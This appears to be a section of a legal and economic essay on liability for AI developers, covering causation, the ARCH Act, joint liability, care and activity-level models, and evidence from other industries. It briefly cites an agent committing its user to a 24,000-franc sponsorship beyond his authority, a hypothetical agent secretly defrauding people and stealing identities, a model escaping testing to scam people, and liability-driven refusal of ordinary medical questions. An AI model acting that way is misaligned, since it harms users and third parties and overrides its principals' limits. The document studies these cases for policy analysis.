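In a civil case, the claimant must normally show that her account is more likely than not to be true. Suppose a certain kind of extremist group has a 1% chance of carrying out an attack in a given year, and access to a model raises this to 3%. Of every three attacks by groups with the model, one would have happened anyway and two would not. The probability that the model caused any one attack is therefore two in three, so the victim recovers in full.

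If the model raises the chance of an attack only from 1% to 1.5%, the extra half a percentage point is a third of the total risk. The attack would probably have happened anyway, so the victim gets nothing. In general, when the risk rises from *p* to *q*, the probability that the model caused a given attack is (*q* − *p*) / *q*, which exceeds one half only if the model more than doubles the risk.

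The distortion is clearer over many cases. Imagine 1,000 such groups, all using the model, and $100 million of damage from each attack:

| Chance of attack | Attacks without the model | Attacks with it | Harm the model causes | Developer pays under the usual rule | Developer pays by probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from 1% to 3% | 10 | 30 | $2 billion | $3 billion | $2 billion |
| Rises from 1% to 1.5% | 10 | 15 | $500 million | Nothing | $500 million |

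The usual rule for proving causation makes the developer pay too much when the model helps a lot and nothing when it helps a little. A widely used model that gives many criminals a small advantage could do a great deal of damage without its developer losing a case. Making liability absolute would not change this, because plaintiffs would still have to prove causation.

Nobody has reliable figures of this kind for real attacks. Developers test how much a model improves people's performance on a dangerous task, but performance on an assigned task only roughly predicts what criminals would do.

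The comparison also depends on what else the attacker could have used. If a rival's model would have helped him just as much, the developer can argue that withholding its own would have changed nothing. Every developer with an equally capable model could make the same argument, so none would be a but-for cause. Courts have faced a similar problem when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, and they can treat both fires as causes. But both fires reached the house, whereas the attacker may have used only one model. A statute could solve the problem by requiring courts to ignore the help he might have got from another developer.

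### Paying by probability or by market share

Under proportional liability, the developer pays each victim's damages multiplied by the probability that the model caused them. A victim with $9 million of losses would receive $6 million in the 3% case and $3 million in the 1.5% case. As the table shows, the developer's total payments then match the harm it caused. Courts in some American states do something similar for patients whose doctors carelessly reduced their chance of recovery.

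Under proportional liability, victims whom the model harmed would recover only part of their losses, while others would receive money for attacks that would have happened anyway. Small increases in risk could also produce a very large number of lawsuits, each with its own dispute about the percentages, unless the law set a minimum. The approach makes most sense where a model affects many cases and nobody can tell which ones it caused, and less sense where a transcript shows what the model contributed.

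Market-share liability deals with a different uncertainty, where the victim knows what kind of product harmed her but not who made it. The leading case is *Sindell v Abbott Laboratories*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1980. Many companies had made DES, a drug that doctors gave to pregnant women, and some of the women's daughters developed cancer years later. Few of the daughters could find out which company had made the pills their mothers took. The court allowed them to recover damages from the manufacturers in proportion to each one's share of the market, unless a manufacturer could prove that it had not made those pills.

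Someone harmed with AI might similarly know that her attacker used an open-weight model but not which one. Market-share liability would fit her case badly, though. Manufacturers made DES to the same formula, so a company's sales were a fair measure of the harm it had done. Open-weight models differ greatly in what they can do and how easily people can remove their safeguards, and people download them for free instead of buying them. Dividing damages by market share would probably make the most popular developer pay for harm done by a less popular but more dangerous model.

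### An integrator's faulty agent

Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that gives a university its model's weights to build a diagnostic tool for rare diseases. The university fine-tunes the model carelessly, and the tool misdiagnoses a patient. The misdiagnosis would not have happened without both the original model and the careless fine-tuning, so both are but-for causes. Under strict liability, the university's carelessness would not ordinarily break the chain of causation, so the developer would have to pay.

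Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would reach this result if the developer had no reason to suspect the university. He compares the developer to a manufacturer of a sound component that another company builds into a defective machine. Courts have refused to hold component makers strictly liable in such cases, partly because the makers cannot insure against every possible use of their parts. He thinks the problem is worse for general-purpose models because they have so many uses.

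*Mehta* may not cover the university's mistake either. An enterprise is liable for its contractors, but the university is a customer running its own activity, and the Indian judges had no reason to consider customers. The developer would be more likely to be liable if the court treated release as a hazardous activity in itself and counted downstream failures among its risks.

An integrator can also cause harm by giving an agent too much authority. Yao discusses a man who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He could not pay it, and spent nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao would examine the log to find where the agent departed from what the man had authorised. The developer, the tool provider or the deployer might be liable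 if the system let the agent commit that much money without a spending limit or a request for confirmation. The man would bear more of the loss if he had knowingly authorised the agent to sign contracts.

This division of responsibility is sensible because it puts the cost on whoever controlled the missing precaution, which in many products will be the integrator. Under absolute liability, the same evidence would matter mainly after the victim had been paid, when the developer tried to recover part of the money. *Operational Agency* adds that a user's failure to intervene cannot be a superseding cause if the developer's design kept the user from seeing what the agent was doing.

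### An altered open-weight model

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the end user may be several steps removed from the developer. One person may remove the safeguards, another may train the model further on dangerous material, and a third may use it to commit a crime. All three acts may be deliberate, but the first is easy to foresee. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safeguards by accident, and that the developer cannot make anyone install a later fix.

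The developer would therefore find it hard to argue that the removal of safeguards was unforeseeable. It would have a better argument if someone had added a capability that the published model lacked, particularly with training methods that did not exist at release. The but-for test would also help the developer if the added training supplied most of that capability and another base model would have served as well.

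The victim's greater problem may be finding out which model the attacker used. As *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains, people who run an open-weight model themselves can disable watermarks and avoid leaving a record of their activity. Even a rule that made developers pay for every misuse would not help a victim who could not identify the developer.

Publishing a model for free does not by itself protect the developer from a lawsuit. Choi, in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, traces the contrary belief to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that once shielded charities from liability for harm they caused. European law puts some of the responsibility on later parties. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) observes that deployers of modified models bear product liability under the revised EU directive. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced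 AI?*, reports renewed calls for wider rules to replace the withdrawn AI Liability Directive.

### What logs and presumptions could prove

A developer that offers its model through an API can record each request and response, and victims can use those records as evidence against it. Ramakrishnan points out that this creates a perverse incentive to publish the weights instead, since the more dangerous form of release leaves less evidence of causation. Under negligence, the developer has to weigh that advantage against the chance that a jury will find the release itself careless. Under strict liability, nothing offsets the advantage, because a victim who cannot prove causation cannot recover, however reckless the release was. He is right that strict liability would not remove the incentive, but most of the proposed statutes would also let victims sue for negligence.

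For systems that somebody does control, Yao proposes that whoever runs the logging must keep tamper-evident records of prompts, approvals and the agent's use of tools. If the records are missing or selective, the court could assume they would have helped the victim, or make the defendant disprove her claim. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill has a similar record-keeping rule, but its ARCH Act does not. The omission is unfortunate because causation is the main thing a claimant under the ARCH Act has to prove.

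Hilbert suggests presuming that a system was defective if it caused a foreseeable kind of harm. That would help in a product liability case, but a claimant under absolute liability does not have to prove a defect. She would need a presumption of causation. Hilbert mentions two compensation schemes that tolerate doubt about causation. One pays people exposed to radiation once it is as likely as not that the exposure caused their illness. The other is the American vaccine scheme, where about 60% of awards come from settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine caused the injury. A presumption for AI might apply once the victim showed that the attacker had used the model for a closely related task. The developer would then have to prove that the model's help made no difference.

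Courts already relax the rules on proving causation in some negligence cases. In *Zuchowicz v United States* (1998), a woman died of a lung disease after a hospital prescribed double the maximum dose of a drug. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it increases the risk of a certain kind of accident, and that accident then happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. In an earlier case, a ship's captain did not search for a crewman who had fallen overboard and was last seen more than five hours before. An appeal court awarded full damages, although nobody could know whether a search would have saved him.

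Ramakrishnan suggests that strict liability might lead judges to dismiss more cases for lack of causal proof, though he calls the idea speculative. Judges are more generous about causation when they have strong evidence of carelessness, and strict liability makes carelessness irrelevant. A victim with such evidence could avoid the problem by also suing in negligence, but one without it would depend on a presumption of causation in the statute.

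### Who pays under the ARCH Act

The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act makes every frontier developer in the "chain of development" liable once its catastrophe thresholds are met. The chain includes the developer of the base model, any developer that substantially enhanced it, and any developer that released the weights. The Act excludes contributions so remote that no reasonable jury could find them a proximate cause.

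The value chain includes models derived through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The bill does not require the original developer's consent, so a company might have to pay for a catastrophe caused by a model that a rival distilled from its own without permission. The company could argue that its contribution was too remote, but the bill names distillation as a way of joining the chain.

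The ARCH Act exempts everyone else from its liability, including independent deployers, integrators, cloud providers and users. The institute reasons that smaller companies can do little to test or repair a frontier model. The exemption comes close to channelling in nuclear law, though victims can still sue exempt firms under other laws, such as negligence. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue instead proposes making both manufacturers and deployers pay for physical injuries regardless of fault. His approach puts more pressure on the companies that decide what an agent may do, while the ARCH Act gives victims fewer and richer defendants to pursue.

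Liability among the developers is joint and several. Suppose an agent shuts down a power grid and causes $2 billion of damage. Developer A trained the base model, developer B greatly improved its hacking ability, and an integrator connected it to the grid's controls without requiring human approval. A court assigns 30% of the causal responsibility to A, 50% to B and 20% to the integrator.

The victims can demand the full $2 billion from either developer, which must then recover the other's share. The integrator is exempt, so A and B must cover its 20%. The bill requires courts to divide the cost by causal contribution but does not specify how to treat an exempt party's share. The natural method is to split the full amount 30 to 50, which makes A responsible for $750 million and B for $1.25 billion. If B can pay only $400 million, A owes the remaining $1.6 billion.

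Many American states limit or have abolished joint and several liability, so that some or all defendants owe only their own shares. If liability were by share alone, A would owe $600 million and B $1 billion, and nobody would cover the integrator's $400 million under the Act:

| Rule | B's position | A pays | B pays | Victims receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several | Can pay in full | $750 million | $1.25 billion | $2 billion |
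| Joint and several | Can pay $400 million | $1.6 billion | $400 million | $2 billion |
| By share alone | Can pay in full | $600 million | $1 billion | $1.6 billion |
| By share alone | Can pay $400 million | $600 million | $400 million | $1 billion |

The victims might recover something from the integrator by proving negligence, but they would need a second legal theory and perhaps a second lawsuit.

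A can fairly complain about paying for 80% of the damage when it was responsible for 30%. But if each company were liable only for its own share, the victims would lose half their compensation because B lacks money and the integrator is exempt, and the victims had no influence over either. A had some choice about whom to supply, though that argument is much weaker if B distilled A's model without permission.

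Jurors may reduce what victims recover by blaming the model itself. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), mock jurors divided the fault for several imaginary accidents. In two cases where the deployer had contributed to the harm, they assigned some fault to the AI system in 39.6% of responses (a leaked manuscript) and 37.1% (lost data). In two cases where the deployer had not contributed, they did so in 15.6% and 9.5%. One participant assigned the system 35% of the fault for deleting files. A model has no money, so where each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault, the victim could lose whatever percentage the jury assigned to the model. The ARCH Act avoids this by providing that a model cannot bear legal responsibility.

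LawAI, a legal research institute, has also recommended that Congress adopt joint and several liability for harm involving AI. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, would go further and make AI companies collectively liable for catastrophic damage, to give them a reason to monitor one another. A company could then have to pay for a disaster that its own models played no part in, so its liability would no longer be based on causation.

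### The five-year rule for open weights

Under the ARCH Act, a developer that publishes weights is liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of the model, or of a model derived from it, within five years of release. The original developer could be liable if a group used an altered version to cause such harm in the fourth year, but a victim in the sixth year would have to prove negligence or find another claim.

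The rule is somewhat hard to reconcile with the rest of the bill. Another clause makes frontier developers liable for "all catastrophic harm" that a frontier model causes, and a developer that releases weights is part of the chain. Read alone, that clause would cover open-weight models with no limit on time or foreseeability. A court would probably apply the more specific rule, because that rule would otherwise have little purpose. The institute's summary also describes five years as the period of liability.

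On that reading, a developer faces less liability for publishing a model's weights than for keeping them private, even though publication cannot be undone. The limit spares developers from indefinite liability for models they no longer control, but it also gives them a legal reason to choose the riskier form of release, as does the difficulty of tracing open-weight models. A fairer limit might end liability only once the published model adds little to what newer models can already do.

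The institute's product liability bill treats alterations differently. The developer can escape liability by proving that someone else substantially altered the model and that the alteration was the proximate cause of the harm. This exception does not cover changes that the developer knew, or should have known, the release would make possible. Removing safeguards by fine-tuning would almost always be such a change.

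### Parent companies and investors

A victim may need to sue a company affiliated with the one that trained the model, as the Indian government did when it sued the plant operator's parent after the Bhopal disaster. The ARCH Act treats a parent as a frontier developer if it controls one through "day-to-day managerial authority" over developing, training, testing or releasing models. The same test applies to subsidiaries and sister companies.

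Passive investors, lenders and individual directors without such authority are not covered. A technology company that owned a large stake in an AI laboratory and rented computers to it would probably escape liability, unless it also helped to run the laboratory's work. The claimants against Union Carbide would have had to show that its managers in America were running the Bhopal factory from day to day, because its majority shareholding would not have been enough by itself.

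This test can make parent companies liable where ordinary company law would protect them, but it also gives them a reason to stay out of safety decisions. A parent that reviewed each release before approving it would be more likely to be liable than one that approved releases without review. Making controlling shareholders liable whether or not they took part would remove that incentive but would discourage some investment.

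### Contracts and people outside them

Developers often use contracts to pass liability to their customers. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's liability, so a developer that paid $750 million to victims could use one to recover the money from an integrator. The ARCH Act voids such promises unless a frontier developer makes them, so Developers A and B could still indemnify each other. The institute's stricter product bill voids any promise by a company in the value chain to indemnify a frontier developer.

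Under the ban, developers could still charge riskier customers more or refuse to serve them. It is less clear whether a developer could sue an integrator for breaking the terms of use and claim its payout to victims as damages. A court might treat that claim as a disguised indemnity. If so, the developer could not recover its loss even from an integrator that had ignored clear safety instructions, although victims could still sue that integrator for negligence.

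In *How Should AI Liability Work?*, the policy writer Dean Ball (2025) proposes giving contracts a much larger role. AI systems would negotiate a separate agreement for each commercial use of an agent, with terms that reflect the estimated risk. A developer might accept much more of the risk for a florist than for a hospital. In return for taking part, it would be protected from tort claims. Ball argues that businesses know their own circumstances better than courts do, and that a contractual promise of compensation is more dependable than the "casino dynamics" of lawsuits. Legislators could set minimum terms, as they do for insurance.

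His case is strong where both sides can understand the risk and bargain over it. A hospital can ask for better terms, buy insurance or choose another model. But Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI covering attacks by OpenAI's agents, and people who live near a power station will never negotiate with the company whose model shuts it down. A reader raises this objection in a comment published with the essay, and adds that the terms a bystander would accept depend on what she could claim without a contract, so she has nothing to bargain with if the law gives her no claim.

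American courts faced a similar problem with manufactured goods. An article in Lawfare recounts that injured people in the 19th century could usually sue only a seller they had a contract with. *MacPherson v Buick* removed that restriction for negligence in 1916. Ball suggests that contracts could provide for compensating third parties, but the two companies would set the amount, and both would have an interest in keeping it low. If the contract also protected the developer from tort claims, an injured third party could not ask a court for more.

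Ball accepts that his system would not suit catastrophes such as an accidental pandemic, and the ARCH Act covers only catastrophes. A state could therefore adopt both, using strict liability for catastrophes and contract for most commercial losses. Third parties injured in smaller accidents would still need a right to sue that a contract between a developer and its customer could not take away.

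## How liability changes spending on safety when the developer can pay

A liability rule prevents accidents only if the prospect of paying changes what a developer does beforehand. Economists study this with a simple model in which a company chooses how much to spend on safety. The model assumes the company can pay any judgment against it. This assumption is unrealistic for the largest disasters, but it separates the effects of the liability rule from those of bankruptcy.

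### The standard model of care

Let *x* be the amount a developer spends on safety before releasing an AI model, *p*(*x*) the chance that the release causes an accident, and *H* the size of the harm. More spending makes an accident less likely, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. The cost to society is the safety spending plus the expected harm:

*x* + *p*(*x*)*H*

This sum is lowest when the last dollar spent on safety reduces the expected harm by one dollar, that is, when −*p*′(*x*)*H* = 1.

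Suppose an accident would cause $1 billion of harm and the developer has four options, each adding precautions to the one before. The figures are invented, and the last column assumes that courts treat spending $12 million on precautions as reasonable care.

| Precautions | Spending | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Developer's cost, strict liability | Developer's cost, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
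| None | $0 | 5% | $50 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| Standard tests | $5 million | 3% | $30 million | $35 million | $35 million |
| Tests and monitoring | $12 million | 1.5% | $15 million | $27 million | $12 million |
| Tests, monitoring and extra safeguards | $20 million | 1% | $10 million | $30 million | $20 million |

Under strict liability, the developer's cost is the same as society's, so it chooses tests and monitoring, the cheapest option overall. It makes the same choice under negligence, because spending $12 million on these precautions frees it from liability. The remaining $15 million of expected harm falls on the developer under strict liability and on the victims under negligence.

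Negligence works this well only if courts set the standard of care correctly. That generally requires them to know how precautions change the chance of an accident, according to The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics' *liability for accidents* (2008). Under strict liability, a court needs to know only what caused the harm and how large it was.

The dictionary's result applies to strict liability where the defendant has a defence if the victim was careless. Absolute liability lacks that defence, so a user who expects compensation whatever he does has somewhat less reason to be careful. This makes no difference to a bystander who could not have avoided the accident.

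### When courts or developers misjudge the risk

If a court knows about the standard tests but not monitoring, it may accept $5 million of precautions as reasonable. The developer then spends no more, and the total cost to society rises from $27 million to $35 million. If the court instead demands the extra safeguards, the developer spends $20 million to avoid a cost of $27 million, although the last $8 million prevents only $5 million of expected harm.

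Weil expects courts to set the negligence standard too low. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), he predicts that they will ask whether a company followed established safety practices, not whether it should have built a system with certain capabilities at all. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he argues that only strict liability rewards a developer for finding new ways to reduce risk. A developer can hardly be negligent for failing to use a method that nobody has invented. This argument is strong in the case of AI because the most valuable precautions may not exist yet.

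Strict liability also has a weakness, because it depends on the developer expecting to pay for the harm it does. Suppose only one victim in three can prove that the model caused her injury. The developer's expected cost is then $15 million with the standard tests and $17 million with monitoring, so it drops the monitoring. Under negligence with the correct standard, it would keep the monitoring, because its expected cost would be $12 million with monitoring and $15 million without. Difficulty in tracing harm to a particular model therefore weakens strict liability more than it weakens a well-set negligence standard.

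An overconfident developer makes the same mistake under strict liability, dropping the monitoring if it believes its model is a third as dangerous as it is. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that the companies most eager to release models may be the ones that most underestimate the danger. Weil counts it as an advantage that liability doesn't require people to agree beforehand on how dangerous AI is, but this also means that each developer acts on its own estimate until an accident proves it wrong. He would require insurance partly so that a more cautious insurer also assesses the risk.

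### How much to do, as well as how carefully

In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the economist Steven Shavell showed that the two rules can have different effects even when courts set the standard of care perfectly. Under negligence, a careful company pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no reason to consider them when deciding how much of an activity to do (its activity level).

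Suppose the release in the example would earn the developer $20 million before safety costs, and nobody else would benefit. Under negligence, the developer spends $12 million on precautions, keeps $8 million and releases the model. But the release also causes $15 million of expected harm, so society loses $7 million. Under strict liability, the developer would bear that loss itself, so it would not release the model.

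Shavell later criticised the American rule that an activity must be uncommon to carry strict liability. He argues in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2019) that the rule leaves common dangers such as hunting, construction and gas transmission poorly controlled. By the same reasoning, dangerous AI models should not escape strict liability merely because many companies learn to build them.

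Weil applies the activity-level argument to frontier AI. In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, he argues that some failures come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent". Since no precaution would have stopped them, he thinks a court would have no grounds to find the developer negligent.

Ramakrishnan replies that a court can find the release itself negligent. Releasing a model despite a serious remaining danger can be described as doing too much of a risky activity or as doing it carelessly, and he finds the second description more natural. Courts have reached such conclusions elsewhere. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to take. In a 1951 English case, Lord Reid thought people should not play cricket at all on a ground where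 they could not avoid putting others at substantial risk.

Ramakrishnan accepts that courts will not ask whether a driver's trip was worth the risk, because society tolerates that kind of risk. He doubts that it tolerates releasing an AI system that may behave dangerously in ways nobody can prevent, and he thinks a jury would be hostile to a developer whose excuse was that nobody could prevent the behavior. He found no case in which an AI developer had made this argument. In its answer in *Raine*, for instance, OpenAI says that it tested its model thoroughly.

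He is probably right that a developer could not escape liability for a reckless release by calling the danger unpredictable. But a court may rule that a company has no duty to refrain from making a product, as the commentary to the *Restatement (Third)* acknowledges. Negligence also has little effect on smaller decisions within a release that is reasonable overall, such as how many agents to run, for how long, and with access to which systems. A jury is unlikely to consider whether the ten-thousandth agent was worth its risk, but under strict liability the developer has to consider this itself.

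### Benefits the developer is not paid for

The activity-level argument changes if the release also brings $10 million of benefits to people who do not pay for it. Society now gains $3 million from the release, but under strict liability the developer still expects to lose $7 million, so it does not release the model. Under negligence it does. This is Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability, and he thinks it is especially strong for general-purpose models because their benefits spread widely.

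Liability can also affect smaller decisions than whether to cancel a release. One of his examples is a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. The developer can shape those answers by training the model on samples and by writing principles for it to follow. The answers might prevent $5 million of harm from accidental overdoses, without earning the developer anything extra, but also help one man to harm himself, for which a court awards $2 million. Under strict liability, the developer would save $2 million by making the model refuse. Under negligence, it would pay only if giving the information was unjustified.

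His diagnosis example is harder for supporters of strict liability. A chatbot that helps doctors suggests a plausible but wrong illness, and the patient dies because of it. Suppose that doctors working alone would miss 100 of every 1,000 serious cases. With the chatbot, they catch 60 of those but miss 20 others they would have caught alone. Missed cases fall from 100 to 60, yet a strictly liable developer could be sued over the 20 new misses and would receive no credit for the 60 cases the chatbot helped catch.

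The traditional answer to this kind of objection, which an English judge gave in 1880, is that the public is better off without a dangerous machine if its profits cannot cover the damage it does. Ramakrishnan thinks this overlooks how developers choose between markets. Some people who use consumer chatbots have serious mental health problems, so a developer might prefer to sell equally profitable services to businesses, even if the public would gain more from the chatbot.

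Shavell and Weil would instead keep strict liability and subsidise the benefits. In principle, a payment of $10 million for the release in the example would turn the developer's expected loss of $7 million into a gain of $3 million. Weil points out that Congress already spends billions on technology subsidies, and he regards freedom from liability as a badly targeted subsidy. In *The limits of liability* (2024), he argues that developers and their customers capture most of the benefits of AI while third parties bear most of the risk. If so, the subsidy would not have to be very large.

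Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not affect decisions about individual capabilities. A developer that receives $100 million a year whether or not its model answers medical questions can still save $2 million by making the model refuse. Only a payment tied to those answers would change the decision. Officials would need great expertise to set such payments for every useful thing a model can do, and he doubts that Congress will create the scheme. The government could instead reimburse developers after each accident, but he notes that this would amount to public compensation that victims have to claim through an expensive lawsuit.

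He is right about the subsidy, but the medicine example depends on who is harmed. The man harmed is the user who misused the answer, so a developer that could still plead the victim's own fault might owe him little or nothing. The objection is strongest against the full Indian rule, which removes that defence. Competition would also discourage needless refusals, since a chatbot that refuses ordinary medical questions will lose customers to one that answers them, though all developers would face the same liability.

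Keeping the defence of the victim's fault would not remove the problem entirely. Ramakrishnan also imagines a user who asks for computer code that could injure a third party, but who will probably use it harmlessly. The developer would have to pay the third party if the user did misuse the code, so it has a reason to block the request. *Where We Are Headed Part II*, a newsletter essay, supports liability for harm before release, such as when a model escapes during internal testing and begins to scam people, but calls it unreasonable to make the developer answer for everything its customers do. The externalised-benefits objection is weakest for internal use, because the developer decides what the model does and is best placed to weigh the risk.

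### What developers look for and reveal

Developers have to look for the dangers that the analysis so far has treated as known, and their findings can help a victim's lawyer. An internal report that a model encourages self-harm could show both that the model is capable of causing the injury and that the company knew. The risk of bad publicity already discourages companies from looking too closely, and Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of lawsuits discourages them further. Makers of cars and chemicals have similar reasons not to look, but regulators can compel them to test and report.

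In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues suggested that replacing negligence with strict liability for certain risks might help, because a victim would no longer need evidence of carelessness. They also suggested requiring developers to investigate and document risks, or counting such work as evidence of care. Ramakrishnan, a co-author, has since become more doubtful about strict liability, and concludes that it makes the problem better in one respect and worse in another. Signs of carelessness would still tend to increase a jury's award. And once causation is nearly all a victim has to prove, evidence that a model can cause a certain kind of harm becomes more damaging to the company.

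Strict liability probably encourages private testing, because a developer that must pay for an accident regardless of fault can save money by finding the danger early and fixing it. But it gives the developer no reason to publish the results. Under negligence, even unpublished results can be costly, because lawyers may obtain internal documents showing that the company knew of a danger and did nothing. A good testing record, however, is a defence only under negligence.

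Negligence suits can also bring more information to light than absolute liability suits, because a claimant who must prove carelessness has to find out how the company made its decisions. The complaint in *Raine* alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week to release its model a day before Google's. Ramakrishnan cites a study by Conor Dwyer Reynolds which found that private lawyers' investigations had helped to initiate car recalls. But the claimant has to pay for this research, and she may fail. The Future of Life Institute calls proving negligence an "impossible burden" when the relevant choices are hidden inside a few laboratories.

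Ramakrishnan prefers regulation that requires developers to investigate risks and lets independent experts check the work. He also suggests that legislatures could make a developer pay additional damages if it failed to discover and disclose a harmful incident, or had not hired independent evaluators. Additional damages for failing to discover and disclose an incident would be useful under any liability rule, because they make it more expensive to stay silent about an incident than to disclose it.

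Weil expects developers to spend too little on safety research even if they have to pay for all the harm they cause. If one company finds a better way to control its models, its rivals can often use the method too, so the company receives only part of the benefit. He suggests prizes and subsidies. Ramakrishnan complains of the same gap between private and public benefit, and Weil agrees that liability cannot close it for safety research.

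### Treating an egregious malfunction as evidence

Ramakrishnan accepts that some victims should not have to investigate a developer's conduct. If a chatbot urges a teenager to kill himself, or tells a psychotic man that his mother really is plotting against him, the behaviour itself suggests that someone was careless. Either the developer failed to test for an obvious danger, or it knew about the danger and released the model anyway.

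He therefore proposes a malfunction doctrine within negligence. The claimant would have to prove that the model behaved in a clearly flawed way and that this injured her. The jury could then find the developer negligent without expert testimony or internal documents, though the developer could still try to show that it took reasonable care. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved that it did.

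American courts already do something similar under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself") when an accident is of a kind that ordinarily results from negligence. Many states also let a jury infer a defect when a product has plainly malfunctioned. For AI, Ramakrishnan suggests two possible tests of a malfunction. Under the first, a model malfunctions if it does something that would be a serious crime or intentional tort if a human did it. Under the second, it malfunctions if it violates a clear expectation of safety. A plausible but mistaken diagnosis would not count as a malfunction under either test, so ordinary negligence would still apply to the doctor's chatbot.

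The doctrine would also help victims who cannot find an expert witness. Many people who understand frontier models used to work for the developers and may still own shares in them. Independent testing organisations often depend on the developers for access to the models.

Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, Senate Bill 358, that uses a similar test but would make the developer liable even if it had been careful. Suppose a user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business, and it secretly sends fraudulent emails and steals people's identities. To hold the developer liable under the bill, the victims would have to show that this would be a tort if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model had intended it or could have foreseen it. Under Ramakrishnan's doctrine, the same behaviour would only be evidence of carelessness, which the developer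 could rebut.

His version still rewards care and limits the effect on useful capabilities, because it applies only when a model has clearly gone wrong. But it works only if egregious behaviour reliably indicates negligence. If even careful developers cannot prevent such behaviour, juries will either blame companies that did nothing wrong, which is close to strict liability, or excuse them and leave the victims uncompensated. The doctrine also does little about activity levels, since a developer that can prove it was careful pays nothing for the remaining harm.

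### Evidence from other industries

No study has measured how liability affects frontier AI developers, and the evidence from other industries is mixed. The closest historical parallel to the choice between negligence and absolute liability is workers' compensation, which most American states adopted in the 1910s. Until then, an injured worker usually had to prove that the employer was negligent, and the employer could often defeat the claim by blaming the worker or a colleague. The new schemes paid regardless of fault and removed most of the employer's defences.

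*Liability for Industrial Accidents* (Chelius 1976) compared states over the early twentieth century and found that deaths from machinery accidents fell under the new no-fault schemes. *Liability Rules and Accident Prevention in the Workplace* (Fishback 1987) found that fatal accidents in coal mines rose. Fishback argued that miners worked with little supervision and were paid by the ton, so more certain compensation made them more willing to take risks, and closer supervision would have cost the owners too much. Both results fit the model of care, since liability without fault worked where the employer controlled the danger and worked badly where the victims controlled much of it. For AI, this favours applying the rule to harm from internal testing and harm to bystanders before extending it to users.

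A later study, Michael Moore and W. Kip Viscusi's *Promoting Safety through Workers' Compensation* (1989), used American records of deaths at work and differences in benefits between states to estimate that the death rate would be at least a fifth higher without workers' compensation. Unlike AI catastrophes, however, workplace accidents are common enough for employers to learn from them and for insurers to adjust premiums. Workers' compensation also pays fixed benefits and generally bars lawsuits against the employer. Logue's proposal for AI has both features, so the results support it better than they support unlimited damages.

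The effect on innovation seems to depend on how heavy the liability is. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), Viscusi and Moore compared manufacturers' liability costs with their research spending. At the average level of liability, these costs raised research spending relative to sales by about 15%, apparently because companies redesigned products to make them safer. At very high levels, they reduced it. Unlimited liability for catastrophes might well reduce a frontier developer's research spending too, although nobody knows how heavy liability would have to be to have this effect in AI.

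Medical implants are a more worrying precedent. After a maker of jaw implants went bankrupt in 1990, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a material used in the implants. DuPont and other large suppliers then stopped selling to makers of permanent implants. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after the suppliers withdrew. Implant patents fell by roughly a third relative to the others, while the suppliers' own patenting of materials hardly changed. A frontier developer that earned little from hospitals might also refuse to serve them, and much of the loss would fall on medical companies and patients. This is good evidence for Ramakrishnan's concern about which markets developers enter. But the suppliers left even though courts mostly ruled in their favour,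 which suggests the cost of defending lawsuits can drive companies away under negligence too.

Ramakrishnan uses vaccines as an example. During the 1980s, lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine helped push its American price from under a dollar a dose to more than eleven dollars, and several manufacturers left the market. Congress responded in 1986 with a no-fault compensation fund and limits on lawsuits. Nora Freeman Engstrom, whom he cites, credits this protection with reviving vaccine research and partly stabilising prices. Vaccines are an extreme case, since each dose is cheap and protects people who never receive it. A chatbot that helps someone write software benefits strangers much less, so the example applies better to AI tools for medicine or cyberdefence than to frontier models in general.

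Damage to a company's reputation may deter it more than the payments do. That would favour a negligence rule, because trials about carelessness are more embarrassing. Ramakrishnan cites work by Jonathan Karpoff and John Lott (1993), who found that companies accused of fraud lost far more market value than their legal penalties could explain. But in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005), Karpoff, Lott and Eric Wehrly found that polluters lost only about as much as their legal penalties. Customers punish a company that cheats them, but seem to care much less when it harms somebody else. If AI customers behave the same way, a developer whose model injures bystanders will suffer little damage to its reputation, and its spending on their safety will depend mainly on the damages it expects to pay.

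## What happens when the damage exceeds the developer's assets

A developer can lose no more than its assets, so if a catastrophe would cause more damage than that, the victims cannot be fully compensated and the developer has too little incentive to prevent it. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages a court could award. Shavell (1986) analysed the effect on incentives in *The Judgment Proof Problem*.

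In his example, someone with $30,000 treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability the same as one that creates $30,000, because either would take everything he owns. A utility with $100 million of assets may likewise build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and may then spend too little on running it safely.

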